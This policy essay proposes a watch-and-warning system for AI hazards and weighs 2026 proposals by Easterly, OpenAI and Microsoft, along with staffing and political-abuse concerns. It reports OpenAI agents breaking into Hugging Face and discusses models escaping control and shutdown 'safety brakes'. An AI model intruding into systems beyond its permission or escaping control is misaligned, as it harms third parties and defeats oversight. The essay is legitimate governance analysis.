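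Vague wording makes calibration even harder. Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, reports that in June 2026 an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. This warning was effectively an outlook, but "months" could end in August 2026 or May 2027. If an outlook has an end date, people can at least tell whether it was wrong. Developers can also cope with poor calibration by assuming the worst about the next model. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes planning as though each new model could reach the company's High level for hacking. This works for preparation that takes little effort, but a watch issued for every model would soon stop being informative.

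Forecasters can give an all-clear because natural hazards pass, usually within days, but a dangerous AI ability persists and spreads to more models. Because the danger does not end when a warning expires, the agency can lift the warning only once the exposed systems are protected or a permanent rule has replaced it. In the hospital case, the rule might require all remote-access software to install urgent fixes automatically.

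People who hear a tornado warning know what to do, but the right response to an AI hazard is only sometimes clear. Organisations facing a hacking threat can install a fix or disconnect. Many are too small to do much alone, so the agency should first contact firms that can protect hundreds of them at once. OpenAI's April plan for giving defenders access to its models also includes companies that protect many downstream users, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. The public can do little about a biological threat until there is a treatment or vaccine, so most default actions fall on AI developers and DNA makers. Nobody has tested a public response to a model that escapes control, so the arrangement needs a rehearsed way to stop the model and should not issue a public warning without a useful instruction.

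### Three proposals from 2026

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, calls for the federal government to convene a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from AI companies would meet with senior intelligence and security officials to study incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. Their classified assessment would go to one White House official, who could order more tests, start an emergency response or alert the president. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law, and points to a CISA programme in which competing companies shared sensitive information about threats.

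A weekly meeting would cut the decision delay sharply, since a new report would wait three and a half days on average. Easterly is also right to give the job to one accountable person. The council would be particularly useful for signals that no single company understands. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible, so a rule that relied on OpenAI's report would have been triggered late.

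The council would help hospitals less, because they cannot read classified assessments. Company leaders would also be helping to judge evidence about their own models. And a group that looks for the most dangerous plausible explanation every week will find many that are wrong. The council would work best deciding on watches, with independent testers and published criteria used for warnings.

*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which OpenAI published on October 21, is strongest on protective work. It sets out how to use the "defender's window", the period before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, companies that host models, organisations that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants more investment in defence and in fixing long-neglected problems such as insecure software and underfunded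 maintenance. According to Cyber Security News, an earlier OpenAI plan backed a real-time coordination hub for cyber defence.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a $1 billion commitment, made in September, to subsidised access to its defensive models, training and technical support for essential services. That is 20 times the cost of the whole hospital response in the worked case, but subsidised access to a company's own product is not the same as cash. A hospital that already knows about its flaws may need an engineer on site more than a better model to find them, so the training and support could be worth more than the access.

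Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published on December 8, comes closest to the arrangement. It calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It would authorize governments in advance to take graduated measures, from demanding information and further tests to limiting computing power. It also proposes setting up a coordinated system for receiving reports, running exercises for severe incidents, and using the months before an ability spreads to strengthen the systems it could be used to attack. Officials could halt frontier releases by mid-2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law*.

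Granting authority in advance would remove much of the decision delay, since officials would not have to argue about their powers during an emergency. Mandatory testing would also reduce the dependence on a developer's word. However, a test "before release" could have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in. Microsoft partly addresses this with limits on AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously and with an external "safety brake" that could pause or shut down a high-risk system. An agency would still need to hear about a model when testers first became worried, rather than when the company was ready to sell it.

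Support for compulsory testing is now broad. In September, OpenAI asked Congress to make safety testing mandatory (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Companies that ask for regulation may hope to shape it, but Microsoft's plan would also burden Microsoft, which, like other cloud providers, would have to check who was using large amounts of computing power.

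### Whether governments have the staff

The United States lacks the people to run this arrangement. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the federal centre for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April was fired within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that CISA, which would have to help the hospitals, has lost roughly a third of its workforce and cut back its assistance to infrastructure operators. CISA has also been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle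 to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

The core would probably be affordable, at roughly $18 million a year for staff. That is nearly double the American centre's budget but less than a quarter of the British one's. Staffing one desk day and night takes about five people, so two desks need ten. Four testing teams of ten and another ten people for forecasts, contacts and drills bring the total to 60, each costing $300,000 a year including overheads. Computing and secure laboratories would add to the cost, and the fund for protective work would be much larger.

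Hiring the right people may be harder than funding their positions. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes hiring difficulties to pay caps, slow hiring processes and rules that make officials sell their investments. It recommends a part-time reserve of technical experts, a special hiring authority and more money for the testing centre, along with protection from political turnover. A reserve suits this work because the need for testers rises suddenly when a watch starts. Its members would often come from AI companies, though, so they should not test their employers' models.

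The default actions make the arrangement depend less on staff, because a watch starts even if an overworked officer does nothing. But an agency with too few staff to cancel mistaken watches would leave needless restrictions in place until the watches expired. A government that cannot afford testers should therefore begin with the contact list, the log and the drills, and add automatic watches once it can repeat the tests on time.

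### Alarms for profit or politics

A developer could exaggerate a danger to sell defensive tools or to justify rules against cheaper open-weight competitors. It could also understate a danger before a release. Independent tests guard against both, but they work better against exaggeration, because the agency will test an ability that a developer reports but may never hear of one that the developer hides.

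Officials with the power to issue AI warnings could use them to punish a company or protect a favoured one. The Trump administration punished Anthropic in a similar way in March 2026, declaring it a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Gregory recounts in *From oversight to coercion*. According to ABC News, officials asked staff at the American testing centre to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

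The arrangement should make interference visible. The criteria for each level are public and the same for every developer, and the official who issues or refuses a warning must publish the panel's advice. A company can appeal within 14 days, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. An allied government's institute could repeat the most disputed tests, which would be easier if countries made their test results comparable, as Microsoft wants. A determined president could still overrule the panel, but people would know that it had happened.

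### Warning instead of prevention

A working alarm system could make developers and governments complacent. Developers might build riskier models because they expect others to handle the consequences, and governments might pay for drills instead of safer software. This danger is greatest where warnings help least, such as when a model escapes its developer's control or helps someone create a new virus, because the public may have no useful way to respond. In those cases, spending on model security, limits on the most dangerous models, and medicines would do more good than faster warnings.

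For hacking, warning and prevention compete less, because much of the protective work, such as installing fixes quickly, is also prevention.

If the log records two agency warnings within a year for the same kind of weakness, the agency should propose a permanent remedy within 90 days, such as a standard for the software or a limit on which models a developer may release. Hospitals should not have to rush to repair the same product every few months because its maker never had to fix the cause.
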